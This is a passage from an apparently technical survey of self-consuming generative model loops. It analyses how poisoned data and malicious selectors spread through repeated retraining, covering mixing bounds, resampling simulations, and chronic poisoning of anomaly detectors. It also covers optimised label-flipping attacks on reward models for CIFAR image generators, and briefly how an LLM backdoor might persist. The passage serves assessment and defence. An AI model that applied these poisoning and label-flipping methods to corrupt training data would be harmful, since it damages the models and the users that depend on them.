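where $\mathrm{Cov}_{min}$ is the lowest covariance in any round. This cannot be right in general. Adding a constant to $\tilde r$ changes none of the attackers' choices, but it multiplies $v$, and with it the covariance, by a constant factor. By subtracting a large enough number from $\tilde r$, one could "prove" that no attack ever pushes the average noticeably below that of the real data.

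The mistake is in the proof, where a division by $\mathbb{E}[v]$ disappears between two lines. A geometric sum also comes out as $1+\lambda$ when it should be $\lambda$. With both corrections, the long-run floor for large $K$ is

$$\mathbb{E}_{data}[u] + \varphi\lambda\,\min_t \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_t(u,v)}{\mathbb{E}_t[v]}.$$

The qualitative result still holds. If the covariance stays positive, users end up at least as satisfied as with the real data. If it turns negative, the guarantee weakens, especially when the self-generated share $s$ is high, because $\lambda = s/(1-s)$ grows from 1 at $s = 0.5$ to 9 at $s = 0.9$. But the guarantee is only a lower bound, so a weaker one does not prove that average satisfaction falls. Wei and Zhang also use image experiments to support their claim that real data is an insufficient defence.

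### An example with two kinds of output

Exact thresholds can be calculated if there are only two kinds of picture, A and B. Users prefer A by $a$, meaning that $r(A) - r(B) = a$, and attackers prefer B by $b$. When shown one of each, a user with $a = 1$ keeps A 73% of the time, and an attacker with $b = 3$ keeps B 95% of the time.

Start with a model that produces almost only A. For large $K$, the carry-over ratio of the rare B pictures is

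$$\rho_B = (1-\varphi)e^{-a} + \varphi e^{b}.$$

B spreads if this exceeds 1, which happens when

$$\varphi > \frac{1 - e^{-a}}{e^b - e^{-a}}.$$

With $a = b = 1$, the threshold is 26.9%. Raising $b$ to 3 lowers it to 3.2%, so fewer attackers can sustain the effect if they are more determined.

B does not necessarily take over once it spreads. As it becomes common, attackers no longer need to favour it so strongly to find one to keep, and the gain per attacker shrinks. If A is rare, the users rescue A by the same mechanism. Setting both carry-over ratios to 1 gives the share of A at which the loop settles:

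$$x^* = (1-\varphi)\frac{e^b}{e^b-1} - \frac{\varphi}{e^a-1}.$$

A value above 1 means A takes over, and a value below 0 means B does. For $a = b = 1$ and $\varphi = 0.4$, the loop settles at about 72% A from any starting point that contains both kinds. Near that share, the remaining gap shrinks by about 18% per round.

These results assume that selectors choose from a huge number of pictures. With $K = 2$, selection matters only when the screen shows one picture of each kind. Let $P_A$ be the probability that the selector then keeps A:

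$$P_A = (1-\varphi)\frac{e^a}{1+e^a} + \varphi\,\frac{1}{1+e^b}.$$

The share of A changes by $x(1-x)(2P_A - 1)$ per round, so whichever kind wins more than half of the mixed pairs takes over completely. The threshold for B becomes 50% at $a = b = 1$ and about 34% at $a = 1$, $b = 3$. The following table includes $K = 4$, which is more realistic, and uses $a = 1$ throughout.

| $b$ | $K$ | B survives if $\varphi$ exceeds | A disappears if $\varphi$ exceeds | Long-run share of A at $\varphi = 40\%$ |
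|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| 1 | 4 | 38% | 62% | 93% |
| 1 | large | 26.9% | 73% | 72% |
| 3 | 2 | 34% | 34% | 0% |
| 3 | 4 | 18.5% | 49% | 26% |
| 3 | large | 3.2% | 64% | 40% |

The large-$K$ limit can greatly overstate an attacker's power to gain a foothold. At $b = 3$, it does so by a factor of more than ten compared with $K = 2$, because when B is rare, attackers who choose between only two pictures seldom see a B picture. But the limit understates how far an attack goes once it succeeds. At $b = 3$ and $\varphi = 40\%$, it predicts that A keeps 40% of the output, whereas A disappears when $K = 2$. An assessor should use the number of options that selectors actually see.

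### How far external data limits the selectors

If the external data contain only A, the earlier recursion implies that a small injection of B dies out when $s\rho_B$ is below 1, where $\rho_B$ is the carry-over ratio of B while it is rare. For $a = b = 1$ and $\varphi = 0.4$, $\rho_B$ is 1.31 at large $K$, so clean external data must make up more than about 24% of each round for B to die out. At $K = 4$, $\rho_B$ is 1.02, and a little over 2% is enough. These figures don't apply if the external data already contain some B, because every round would then reintroduce it.

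A cruder limit requires no knowledge of the attackers at all. Ferbach and colleagues show that a loop that starts from its external (reference) distribution and mixes it in every round stays close to it if $\lambda < 1/(K-1)$, which is the same as $s < 1/K$. Their proof uses only the fact that $H(x)$ never exceeds $K$. That holds for any selectors, honest or not, because nobody can keep an output that isn't on the screen. So if a fraction $q$ of the reference data is poisoned, selection can never raise the poison share above

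$$q\,\frac{1-s}{1-sK}.$$

This is the mixing limit from the earlier recursion, with $\rho$ set to its worst possible value, $K$. At $K = 4$, poison can grow at most 1.5-fold if 10% of the data is self-generated and at most fourfold if 20% is. At 25% or more, the bound does not limit growth.

The same threshold appears in a result about small changes in taste. Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025), in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, let every judgement vary randomly, both within and between people. They show that without reference data, a bounded change in the reward can completely change the long-run outcome. For example, if users like two outputs almost equally, a slight change in the reward decides which one eventually fills the whole dataset. For finite $K$, they prove that once the reference share exceeds $(K-1)/K$, or 75%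 at $K = 4$, the loop converges to a unique distribution that is stable under such changes.

Their result does not show what organised attackers can do. In their theory, the variation is independent across the outputs on the screen. At large $K$ it averages into a single score for each output, so only the outputs with the top average score survive. The preferences of attackers who consistently favour B do not average out, so A and B can coexist in the two-type example.

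### Filters in sequence

In practice, a developer's filter often comes before the users' choice. *The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2025) studies a loop in which the model's owner selects first and the public then selects from the new model's output. If they share any favourites, only those survive. Otherwise, the owner's favourites survive and the public's preferences matter only among them. On this account, controlling the owner's filter would give an attacker far more power than controlling the public's choices.

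However, this advantage depends on the idealised assumption that the next model's distribution equals the owner's selection, whatever the public later keeps. If the next round instead starts from the outputs that passed both filters, the two filters' weights multiply at large $K$, and the output with the highest sum of the two rewards dominates, regardless of which filter came first. An assessor therefore has to find out which outputs are used to train the next model.

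When both people and filters select the outputs, an uncompromised filter can increase the share of selections attackers need. In the two-type example with $a = 1$ and $b = 3$, attackers need 3.2% of the selections at large $K$ without a filter, and 11.9% if the developer first applies one that also prefers A by 1.

Falahati and colleagues also prove that when the owner's and public's favourites differ, their mechanism cannot do all three of the following: preserve the outputs that only one side favours, give both sides equal influence, and reach a result that does not depend on the starting distribution. They present this as a general limit on this type of repeated selection, but it does not apply when selectors are mixed within a round. For example, with $\varphi = 50\%$, $a = b = 1$ and large $K$, the two-type loop gives both groups equal influence and settles at an even split from any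 start that contains both kinds.

### When exposure changes what people prefer

So far the users' reward has stayed fixed, so if the attackers leave while some A remains, the users gradually restore it. But people may come to like what they see often. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, represent each output by a list of features and the users' taste by a vector $w$ in the same space. The reward of an output is the match between its features and $w$, multiplied by a sharpness $\tau$. After each round, taste moves a fraction $\beta$ of the way towards the average features of the new model's output:

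$$w_{t+1} = (1-\beta)\,w_t + \beta \times \text{average features}.$$

Without reference data, any output can become the only one the model produces and the only one users want. Wei and colleagues call this "winner lock-in" and prove that the model and its users reach this state if they start close enough to it. For outputs with unrelated features, their proof requires that the eventual winner already make up at least 87.5% of the model's output and that users' taste already lean strongly towards it.

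Their experiments show lock-in from a much lower starting point. An image generator trained on ten classes of small pictures went from about 10% airplanes to over 95% in 20 rounds when users initially preferred airplanes, and it converged on cats when they initially preferred cats. These runs are weak evidence about changing tastes, though. With $\beta = 0.01$, taste retains about 82% of its original component after 20 rounds, and the preference was so strong ($\tau = 5$) that airplanes would have dominated even if taste had never changed.

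Temporary poisoning of the loop could have a permanent effect. Suppose there are two kinds of picture, A and B, with unrelated features, and users initially want only A. If attackers keep the model producing almost only B, the users' preference for A over B falls from 1 towards −1 and crosses zero after about 69 rounds at $\beta = 0.01$, or 7 rounds at $\beta = 0.1$. After that, the users' own choices will keep pushing the model towards B even if the attackers stop. The attackers could stop somewhat earlier and still have this effect, because the users' preference keeps moving towards B while A is recovering.

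Wei and colleagues prove that, with enough reference data, the loop reaches the same end state from any starting point. Their proof guarantees this only when the self-generated share is below one sixth, even for users with almost no preferences, and below one part in ten billion at $\tau = 5$. They acknowledge that the constants behind these limits are worst-case values. In their experiments, the classes stayed close to equal with a self-generated share of 10%, whether users initially preferred airplanes or cats.

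When the reference data determine the end state, choosing their composition is a way to control it. Wei and colleagues designed a reference set to keep four classes above 8% each. It succeeded when reference data made up 33% of each round's data, while an evenly balanced set failed at 50%. An attacker who can alter the reference data could favour other classes in the same way.

### When models train on each other's selected output

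If a service trains its model on pictures from a rival's site, the choices of the rival's users also affect that model. Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, analyse two models that train on a mixture of real data, unselected output and selected output, some of it from the other model. They prove that both models settle at an equilibrium if each receives enough real data every round. They then examine how this equilibrium changes if one developer adds more human-selected data.

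More selection by a model's own users improves its match with their preferences when there is only one model, but can worsen the match when there are two, even if the selected data alone would improve it. Suppose selection makes a text model's captions one unit more vivid, which its users want, but also one unit less accurate. An image model learns from the captions, and its pictures influence the next captions. If half of any loss of accuracy comes back in this way, the initial loss of 1 builds up to 2 ($1 + \frac12 + \frac14 + \dots$). If each unit of lost accuracy also reduces vividness by 0.9 units, the captions end up 0.8 units less vivid than before ($1 - 0.9 \times 2$).

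Zhang and colleagues make this point with a different numerical example, in which the feedback is too strong for retraining ever to reach the equilibrium they analyse. One kind of disturbance grows 1.64-fold every time it passes through both models. In the caption example, disturbances die out, so the reversal does not depend on an unstable loop.

The researchers also tested two image generators, one whose users preferred warm colours and one whose users preferred cool ones. Each round's training data was initially half real and half human-selected. The researchers then added 2,000 selected pictures to the warm model's 8,000 training examples. This improved the warm model's match with its own users when at most 30% of its synthetic data came from the cool model, but worsened it in a setting where that share was larger. Adding selected data for the warm model also tended to hurt the cool model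 when the cool model took all its synthetic data from the warm one. In both directions, honest users of one service affected the other much as malicious selectors would, so finding and removing attackers would not solve the problem.

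## Testing the prediction in simulations

The formulas so far describe averages, and most assume that the carry-over ratio is constant. The easiest way to check them is to run the loop on a known distribution, such as a bell curve, instead of photographs or text. The researcher can then measure every error against the true distribution. An ordinary computer can run thousands of rounds, and the researcher can easily change one factor, such as the self-generated share, while keeping everything else fixed.

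### Choosing a distribution and a measure

The simplest simulations use a list of categories, such as "poisoned" and "clean". The model counts how often each category occurs in its training data and generates each at the same rate. According to *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning* (2024), this suits language models, which estimate word frequencies. Researchers more often represent image generators with Gaussians, because pixels vary almost continuously and no picture's probability ever reaches exactly zero.

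A model that fits a single Gaussian estimates only a mean and a variance. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (Xu, He and Cheng, 2025) describes retraining such a model on its own output as a random walk, in which each estimate is a random step away from the previous one. Larger samples make the steps smaller. If the true variance is 1 and every round has $n$ samples, the estimated mean has a variance of $T/n$ after $T$ rounds. Doubling the sample size every round instead keeps this variance below $2/n$, twice what it would be with real data alone.

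Their result for the variance shows that an average over runs can misrepresent a typical run. When the mean is known and only the variance is estimated each round, the average squared error grows without limit, yet the variance shrinks towards zero in almost every run. The average error grows because the variance becomes very large in a few runs. With 100 samples per round, the variance in a typical run drops to about 1/20,000 of its original value after 1,000 rounds, while the average variance over all possible runs stays exactly the same.

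A single Gaussian is a poor choice for studying poison, though. Suppose the clean data have mean 0 and variance 1, and an attacker replaces 10% of them with points centred on 3. The fitted curve moves to 0.3 and widens to a variance of 1.8, and the next batch contains no separate cluster of poison to count. A Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of several bell curves, can fit a separate curve to the poison. A kernel density estimate puts a small bell curve on every training example and adds them up. Generating from it means picking an old example at random and adding a little noise, so this copies poison at the existing rate but blurs it a bit more each round.

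The most direct measure is the poison share, which is easy to compute if the simulation labels each sample. Two other common measures compare the model's whole output with the truth:

- The *Wasserstein distance* is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. If 10% of the output sits 3 units away from where it belongs, the distance is 0.3.
- The *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) compares how similar samples are within each distribution with how similar they are across the two. "Similar" usually means close together, on a scale that the researcher chooses.

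The Wasserstein distance and maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) are both proportional to the poison share if the rest of the output matches the real distribution perfectly. But the Wasserstein distance keeps growing as the poison moves further from the real data, while MMD levels off once the two are clearly separate. Neither measure separates the effect of poison from ordinary sampling error.

### A replacement loop as random resampling

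Take a loop with two categories, 1,000 samples per round, no external data and a model that copies frequencies perfectly. Each round then draws 1,000 samples with replacement from the previous 1,000. If $i$ of the $N$ current samples are poisoned, the probability of having $j$ in the next round is

$$\binom{N}{j}\left(\frac{i}{N}\right)^j\left(1-\frac{i}{N}\right)^{N-j}.$$

This formula is the core of the Wright–Fisher model, which population geneticists use for gene variants that spread or disappear by chance, as *An introduction to the mathematical structure of the Wright–Fisher model* explains. *Structural Drift* applied the same mathematics to chains of learners, each learning from the previous one. In *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, Gilestro (2026) shows that the mathematics matches retraining exactly if the learner reproduces the observed frequencies.

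If a simulation starts with 10 poisoned samples, they make up 1% of the data. As with the okapis, the poison's chance of taking over equals its starting share, so it takes over in 1% of runs and vanishes in the other 99%.

How long does this take? Let $T(x)$ be the expected number of rounds from a share of $x$. In one round the share changes by zero on average, with a variance of $x(1-x)/N$. For large $N$, this leads to the equation

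$$-1 = \frac{x(1-x)}{2N}\,T''(x), \qquad T(0) = T(1) = 0,$$

which *The iPod Model* (2014) uses in a rescaled form. The solution is

$$T(x) = -2N\left[x\ln x + (1-x)\ln(1-x)\right],$$

a classic result that *Allelic Entropy and Times until Loss or Fixation of Neutral Polymorphisms* relates to entropy. For $N = 1{,}000$ and $x = 0.01$ it gives about 112 rounds.

Few runs last close to the overall average of 112 rounds. *Bridging Wright-Fisher and Moran models* (2024) separates this average from the average for each outcome. In the case considered here, runs in which the poison vanishes last 93 rounds on average, and runs in which it takes over last about 1,990. Half of all runs lose the poison within about 27 rounds, but slow runs raise the average for vanishing to 93. Plots of individual runs, such as the 25 two-category runs in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj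 and Khandavally, 2024), show these differences.

In the short term, the number of poisoned samples matters more than their share of the data. Ten poisoned samples among 10,000 also have a 50% chance of vanishing within about 27 rounds, although their chance of taking over is only a tenth as large.

In the simulations of *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024), training on the output of several recent models delayed total collapse, where a model produces only a single outcome, but did not prevent it. When the training data also included the original real data, the models got worse at first but soon levelled off.

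### Adding external data to the simulation

Gilestro calculates how much diversity survives if each round combines $n$ generated samples with $m$ fresh external ones, where diversity is the chance that two random samples differ. When $m$ is much smaller than $n$, the surviving diversity depends almost entirely on $m$. One fresh sample per round preserves two thirds of the source's diversity, and ten preserve 95%. The simulations agree with the formula to within 0.5%.

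This seems to conflict with the earlier recursion for mixing, which uses only shares. But the recursion gives the average amount of poison and how quickly it builds up, while Gilestro's formula also determines how far individual runs stray from that average. If a fraction $q$ of the fresh samples is poisoned, the long-run variance of the poison share is

$$q(1-q)\,\frac{n+m}{n+2nm+m^2}.$$

With 900 generated samples, 100 fresh ones and $q = 10\%$, the poison share averages 10% with a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points. Making both sample counts ten times smaller leaves the average unchanged but raises the standard deviation to 6.7 points. Returning to 1,000 samples in total but keeping only 10 fresh ones reduces it only slightly, to 6.6 points. An assessor who tests a scaled-down loop should therefore expect much noisier results than from the full-size loop.

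Real networks do not copy frequencies exactly. When Gilestro put small neural networks through the same loop, those that generate sequences gave some probability to items they had never seen, so they lost diversity more slowly than pure resampling would. An image autoencoder favoured its most common outputs and lost diversity faster. The resampling model reproduced each result with one added parameter, a constant rate of random change for the sequence networks and a sampling temperature for the autoencoder.

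A network that makes the first error could bring back a poisoned item after it had disappeared from the data. A network that makes the second would have a carry-over ratio below 1 while the poison is rare and above 1 once it is the most common output, so a ratio measured at one poison share might not hold at another.

### A bias that fades

Wang and colleagues tested their convergence theorems for accumulation on a mixture of two Gaussians, one centred on −2 with 35% of the probability and a wider one centred on 1 with the rest. Each round added 50 real samples and enough generated ones to reach the chosen self-generated share $s$ (450 at $s = 0.9$). They ran 2,000 rounds, repeated each experiment 50 times and averaged the results. They used three generators: the empirical distribution, which resamples the pool; a kernel density estimate whose bell curves narrow over time; and a small neural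 network.

Under the theory, the distance from the truth in these tests should shrink at least as fast as $t^{-\min(1/2,\;1-s)}$. On a graph with two logarithmic axes, this power law is a straight line whose slope is the exponent. Wang and colleagues fitted lines to the measured Wasserstein and MMD distances and compared the slopes with the predictions for self-generated shares from 0 to 90%.

The measured slopes followed the predicted pattern, and convergence slowed when less than half of each batch was real. Wang and colleagues call the results "broadly consistent" with the theory and graph the comparison, but they don't quantify the gaps. Small gaps would be hard to detect anyway. At $s = 0.9$, the predicted distance falls by only 21% between rounds 200 and 2,000, and it would fall by 29% if the true exponent were 0.15 instead of 0.1. Still, the simulations show that simple loops can converge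 about as slowly as the theorem's upper bound permits.

In a second set of simulations, the real data were biased at first. A fraction of the real samples came from a third Gaussian, centred on 3, and in round $t$ this fraction was

$$0.2\,(t+5)^{-q},$$

where a larger $q$ means a faster cleanup. At $q = 0.25$, the biased fraction falls from about 13% in the first round to 2.7% in round 3,000. At $q = 0.75$, it falls from about 5% to 0.05%.

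Wang and colleagues combined three values of $q$ with three self-generated shares (25%, 50% and 75%) and again report that the slopes matched the prediction. This test is weaker than the nine combinations make it look, because every generator had the same baseline exponent, $p = 1/2$. The theory therefore predicts a slope of either 0.25 or 0.5 in every case, and the simulations never varied one of the three quantities in the theorem.

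A correct slope also doesn't determine how much poison is left. With half of each batch self-generated and $q = 0.25$, the recursion for accumulation implies that almost 5% of the pool is still poisoned in round 3,000, compared with 2.7% of the incoming real data. Both figures eventually fall at the same rate, but the pool lags behind. An assessor who measured only the incoming data would underestimate the poison in the training set by almost half.

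### Selection among eight clusters

Simulations can also test the theory of malicious selectors. Wei and Zhang used a two-dimensional mixture of eight tight clusters, spaced evenly around a circle of radius 2. The users' reward is zero within a distance of 3 from one chosen cluster and rises by 10 for each unit beyond that. The reward is therefore 0 at five clusters, including the chosen one, about 7 at two others, and 10 at the cluster directly opposite the chosen one.

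In each round the model generated 10,000 points, and a reward model selected 5,000 of them to train the next version. A cluster's share can therefore at most double in each round, so even with perfect selection the favoured cluster needs at least three rounds to grow from one eighth of the output to all of it.

The attackers tried to lower the covariance between the two rewards by flipping the labels in 20% or 50% of the pairwise comparisons used to train the reward model. In the published algorithm, a single reward model trained on the altered comparisons makes all the choices, so these percentages are not the malicious selector share $\varphi$. The experiment therefore tests the attack more than the theory's formula, and an assessor can't use it to find the value of $\varphi$ at which a loop fails.

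Wei and Zhang present the results as plots of the generated points, without numerical scores. They conclude that under the 50% attack, adding a large amount of real data brings the output back to the real distribution but not to what users prefer. Real data are spread evenly over the eight clusters and have an average reward of about 3, whereas honest selection could eventually reach 10. Real data can thus undo the damage from the attack, but they also cancel most of the benefit of honest selection.

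### Gaussian mixtures as stand-ins for language models

Wang, Pang and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLM Web Dynamics* that a Gaussian mixture, which combines a few bell curves, can represent a language model for a limited purpose. If a language model answers the same prompt many times, and another program turns each answer into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, the answers form a cloud of points. A Gaussian mixture can approximate the shape of that cloud. It also takes little compute to simulate and is simple enough to prove things about.

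In the language-model version of the simulation, three chat models from Meta, DeepSeek and Mistral answered a question about the future of Bitcoin after reading a random half of a shared pool of posts. The pool began with 20 human posts, and each model added one answer per round. Over 60 rounds, which took about 8 hours, a measure of the distance between the models' average answers fell from over 20 to around 5, and the final answers were almost identical.

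In the mixture version, three mixtures also shared a pool, and each updated itself using a random half of it. All three used the same two bell curves, centred on −5 and 5, and differed only in the weight they gave each. Their weights converged too, as Wang, Pang and colleagues prove they must.

The resemblance is encouraging but loose. The language models only read new posts and were not retrained, so the results leave out any effect of retraining on their parameters. The measure also tracks agreement between models, not accuracy. The distance would have fallen even if an attacker had filled the pool with false claims and all three models had come to repeat them.

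Because its curves are fixed, such a mixture also limits which poisoning attacks a researcher can simulate. It can represent an attack that makes an existing kind of answer more common, but not one that introduces a new kind. It also describes the answers to only one prompt. To simulate a backdoor, a researcher would need at least two mixtures, one for prompts with the trigger and one for prompts without it, and a rule for how training on one affects the other. That rule largely determines whether the backdoor persists, and the researcher cannot get it from the simulation.

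### Detectors that retrain on the data they accept

Security researchers studied a similar loop years before generated data became a concern. An anomaly detector learns what normal network traffic looks like and flags everything else. To keep up with changing traffic, it periodically retrains on data it has accepted as normal. Its decisions therefore determine its next training set, although it generates no data itself. An attacker can exploit this by sending traffic that is slightly unusual but still accepted, so that each retraining makes the detector a little more permissive.

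Suppose a detector accepts any point within a distance $r$ of the average of all the points it has accepted so far. If there are $n$ points and the attacker adds one at the very edge, the average moves by $r/(n+1)$. After $k$ such points it has moved by about

$$r\ln\left(1+\frac{k}{n}\right).$$

If the detector keeps all its data, moving its average by $3r$ takes about 19 attack points for every original one. If it instead keeps only $n$ points and each new one replaces a typical old one, every attack point moves the average by $r/n$, so $3n$ points are enough. Keeping old data makes this detector much harder to shift, just as accumulation slows the build-up of poison in a generative loop.

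Clean traffic pulls the average back. If a fraction $\eta$ of the accepted points comes from the attacker and the clean points are centred on zero, the average of the fixed-size detector settles at $\eta r/(1-\eta)$. This is $r/9$ when $\eta = 10\%$. But as $\eta$ approaches 50%, the average approaches $r$ and the detector starts to reject clean traffic, which weakens the pull and lets the attacker move the average further. Kloft and Laskov analysed attacks on detectors that keep learning in *Online Anomaly Detection under Adversarial Impact* (2010).

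*BEBP* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2018) tests a related attack called chronic poisoning. In each round, the attacker adds examples that lie close to the malicious data but that the current detector still classifies as normal. The detector then retrains on the enlarged dataset. On an artificial dataset of 100 points, the boundary between normal and abnormal moved towards the centre of the abnormal points within five rounds for all six types of classifier.

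They then ran 15 rounds on three collections of network traffic, with a poisoning ratio of 7% and 10 repeats. The accuracy of three of the classifiers on one collection, KDDCUP99, shows how differently the same attack can unfold:

| Classifier | Before the attack | Round 5 | Round 10 | Round 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 93% | 61% | 43% | 37% |
| Logistic regression | 98% | 93% | 87% | 81% |
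| Support vector machine (polynomial) | 93% | 85% | 79% | 40% |

Naive Bayes failed early, while the support vector machine lost about 14 points in ten rounds and then 39 in the next five. On another dataset, logistic regression's accuracy on one evaluation set rose during the first five rounds before it fell. A short test could have missed these later drops.

The 7% limit applies to each round, and the procedure adds no new clean data between rounds. If the attacker uses the full allowance, poison makes up at least half of all the examples labelled normal by round 15. These results therefore do not show that a detector fails when 7% of its data is poisoned. A detector that also receives fresh clean traffic should perform better, as in the simple example above.

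The attack also differs from those in the earlier recursions, where the attacker adds the same kind of poison every round. Here the attacker adapts the poison to the latest detector, so each round's poison goes just beyond what the previous round made acceptable. A fixed $\varepsilon$ and $\rho$ can't describe that process, because the poison's effect changes each round.

### What a simulation report must state

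To repeat a simulation, a reader needs to know the starting distribution, the generator and all its settings, and whether each round restarts training or continues from the previous model. A report of the simulation must also give the number of generated, clean and poisoned samples in every round, because shares alone do not determine how much the runs vary. It should state which old data remain in the training set. If it gives the amount of poison as a percentage, it must specify whether that is a percentage of that round's additions, the whole pool or the original dataset.

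The report should state the distribution of the poison, when the attack starts and stops, and whether the attacker adapts to the current model. If anyone selects outputs, the report should also state how many options they see or what fraction they keep.

The slope also needs to be measured carefully, because the fitted value depends on which early rounds the researcher leaves out and doubles if the distance is squared. Wang and colleagues specify squared MMD in their appendix for the runs with fading bias. Some settings also differ between their main text, which gives 50 repeats and 2,000 rounds, and their appendix, which lists 100 repeats for the two simpler generators, 3,000 rounds for the runs with fading bias and 500 for the neural network. They have published their code, so readers can check.

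Finally, the report should show how individual runs ended, not just their average. In the resampling example, poison takes over in 1% of runs, so an experiment with 50 repeats has a 61% chance of including no takeovers. A 95% chance of seeing at least one requires about 300 repeats.

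## Testing the prediction with image generators

A simulated model can copy frequencies exactly, but an image generator does not count them. Most current image generators are diffusion models. During training, the software adds random noise to pictures, and the network learns to predict that noise. To generate a picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, guided by a caption in text-to-image models. Nothing in this procedure forces the model to reproduce the exact frequency of a class, a flaw or a combination of features, so researchers have to measure the carry-over ratio $\rho$, usually with a second network that labels the generated pictures.

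### Honest and altered selection

Wei and Zhang tested their attack on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small pictures in ten equally common classes, from airplanes (class 0) to trucks (class 9). In each round, a diffusion model generated 50,000 pictures, a reward model selected 25,000 of them, and the next version trained on the selection. The simulated users preferred lower-numbered classes, so the reward fell by one per class, from 10 for an airplane to 1 for a truck. A parallel experiment used CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, with rewards from 100 down to 1.

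The reward model learned from pairs of pictures, each labelled with the one users preferred. For the attacks, Wei and Zhang flipped 20% of these labels, choosing them either at random or by optimising for the most negative covariance.

| Selection on CIFAR-10 | Generated classes | Users' average reward |
|---|---|---|
| No flipped labels | More and more airplanes | Rose steadily |
| 20% flipped at random | Airplanes and automobiles kept a reasonable share | Rose slightly, then fluctuated |
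| 20% flipped by optimisation | Mostly horses, ships and trucks | Fell continuously |

The random attack gave different results each time. In one of two further runs, the reward kept rising late in the experiment, and in the other it gradually fell. On CIFAR-100, the optimised attack pushed the output towards classes 60 to 99 and lowered the average reward, whereas honest selection raised it. Picture quality did not drop much in any of these runs, so a developer who monitored only quality would have missed the attack.

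The attacker's choice of labels matters so much because random flips shrink the majority that prefers the better of two classes, but never reverse it. Two neighbouring classes differ by one reward point, so users prefer the better one 73% of the time, and random flips lower this to 64%. With enough comparisons, the reward model should still rank the classes correctly, and the attack should only slow the improvement. The run in which the reward fell suggests that there were too few comparisons, or that the learned reward model was too unstable, for the random errors to cancel out.

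An attacker who chooses which labels to flip can do far more with the same 20%. If all classes are equally common, exactly 20% of random pairs are six or more classes apart, such as an airplane and a truck. Suppose users always prefer the better class, and the attacker flips only those pairs. Each of the five best classes then beats five of the nine others, and each of the five worst beats four. A standard reward model fitted to these results would favour the top five over the bottom five by only 60 to 40, and would score the classes within each group equally. One of the simpler attacks in the study similarly flips the pairs with the largest difference in reward.

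### What one round can show

Wei and Zhang also compared several attacks after a single round. For reference, a set with equal numbers of all ten classes has an average reward of 5.5.

| Method | Average reward after one round |
|---|---|
| Honest selection | 6.36 |
| Optimised flips, attacker and target use different reward models | 5.65 |
| Optimised flips, both use the same reward model | 5.60 |
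| Flipping pairs with the largest reward difference | 5.60 |
| Flipping pairs that contain an extreme reward | 5.56 |
| Searching many random sets of flips for the best trade-off | 5.47 |

In one round, the attacks mostly cancelled the benefit of selection but did not push the reward clearly below that of a balanced set. The differences between attacks are small and, without repeated runs, are weak evidence for ranking them. Wei and Zhang describe the two simpler methods as less effective, citing higher average rewards, but the rewards for those methods were about the same as for the optimised flips or slightly lower.

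The many-round curves show larger effects because selection compounds. If, in one round starting from a balanced set, each class grows about 11% more than the class ranked just below it, the average reward is 6.36 and airplanes go from 10% to 15% of the output. If this happened every round, airplanes would reach 65% after ten rounds, and the average reward would be 9.5.

But compounding does not fully explain the decline under attack. Even the most effective attack ended its first round only 0.03 below 5.5, and ten such steps would lower the average to about 5.2, which would not produce a model that makes mostly horses, ships and trucks. One likely reason for the larger decline is that the attacker chooses new flips in every round, based on what the model currently produces. Another is that the mixture can change without changing the average. For instance, the average reward would stay the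 same if deer and dogs replaced equal numbers of airplanes and trucks.

### Why the 20% is not the malicious selector share

A single reward model trained on the partly flipped labels makes every selection, as in the simulations with eight clusters. In the theory's terms, $\varphi$ is therefore 100%, and the attackers' taste is a distorted version of the users' taste.

This setup gives the attacker more power than they would have as 20% of the selectors. People who make 20% of all selections see a random 20% of the screens, so honest users decide four fifths of the contests between an airplane and a truck. In the experiment, the attacker can use every flip on the most useful pairs and completely reverse their outcomes. In the earlier example with two kinds of picture and two options per screen, attackers needed between 34% and 50% of the selections, depending on how strongly they preferred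 their own kind. The CIFAR results are good evidence that a few well-chosen labels can redirect a loop, but they do not show that attackers who make 20% of the selections could do the same.

### Adding real pictures

Wei and Zhang then mixed real CIFAR-10 pictures, in several proportions, into the data selected under the optimised attack. As with the eight clusters, this moved the output back towards the real data but not towards what users preferred, and they conclude that real data fails as a defence. But in a later table of related work, Wei and colleagues say that real data improved robustness in this same study.

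The loop keeps half of the generated pictures, so the earlier ceiling on growth through selection applies with $K = 2$. Suppose the loop starts from the real distribution and three quarters of every round's data is real, with 10% of it showing trucks. The truck share can then never exceed

$$0.10 \times \frac{0.75}{1 - 2 \times 0.25} = 15\%.$$

Airplanes have the same ceiling no matter how much users like them. If only half the data is real, the formula's denominator is zero, so it gives no ceiling.

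### Damage without an attacker

An image generator retrained on its own output can also go wrong without an attack. Bohacek and Farid chose 900 photographs of faces, 30 from each of 30 combinations of age, race and gender, and used Stable Diffusion 2.1 to generate a variation of each. They retrained the model on the generated faces, used it to generate 900 more, and continued for five rounds. In other runs they mixed in real photographs. The mixture with the smallest generated share had one generated face and 29 real ones per demographic group, or 3.3% generated.

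Quality improved slightly in the first round, but by the fifth, every model retrained on a mixture that included generated faces produced highly distorted pictures. A control model retrained only on real photographs showed no damage, so repeated retraining alone was not enough to cause the distortion. In the runs with only generated faces, the researchers tried matching the colours to those of real photographs and replacing the worst faces before each round, but neither prevented the collapse.

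After retraining on 25% generated faces, the model often put the same textured artefacts into pictures for prompts unrelated to faces, such as a dog walker in a field of sunflowers.

The result at 3.3% is hard to reconcile with the mixing recursion. With $s = 1/30$, a flaw can grow from round to round only if each model produces it more than 30 times as often as it occurred in the training data. The stability theorem of Bertrand and colleagues also allows far more generated data than this, if its other conditions hold. But the recursion covers only flaws in the data, not those that build up in the parameters, and the theorem applies only if the model starts close enough to the best fit. The study also covers only one model, one small set of faces and, apart from the controls, one sequence of models per mixture. It shows that a small generated share can be harmful, but 3% is not a general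 threshold.

Bohacek and Farid then tried to repair the 25% model with five more rounds on real photographs alone. They evaluated its pictures with two common measures. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares the statistics of generated and real pictures, and lower is better. The CLIP score measures how well a picture matches its caption, and higher is better.

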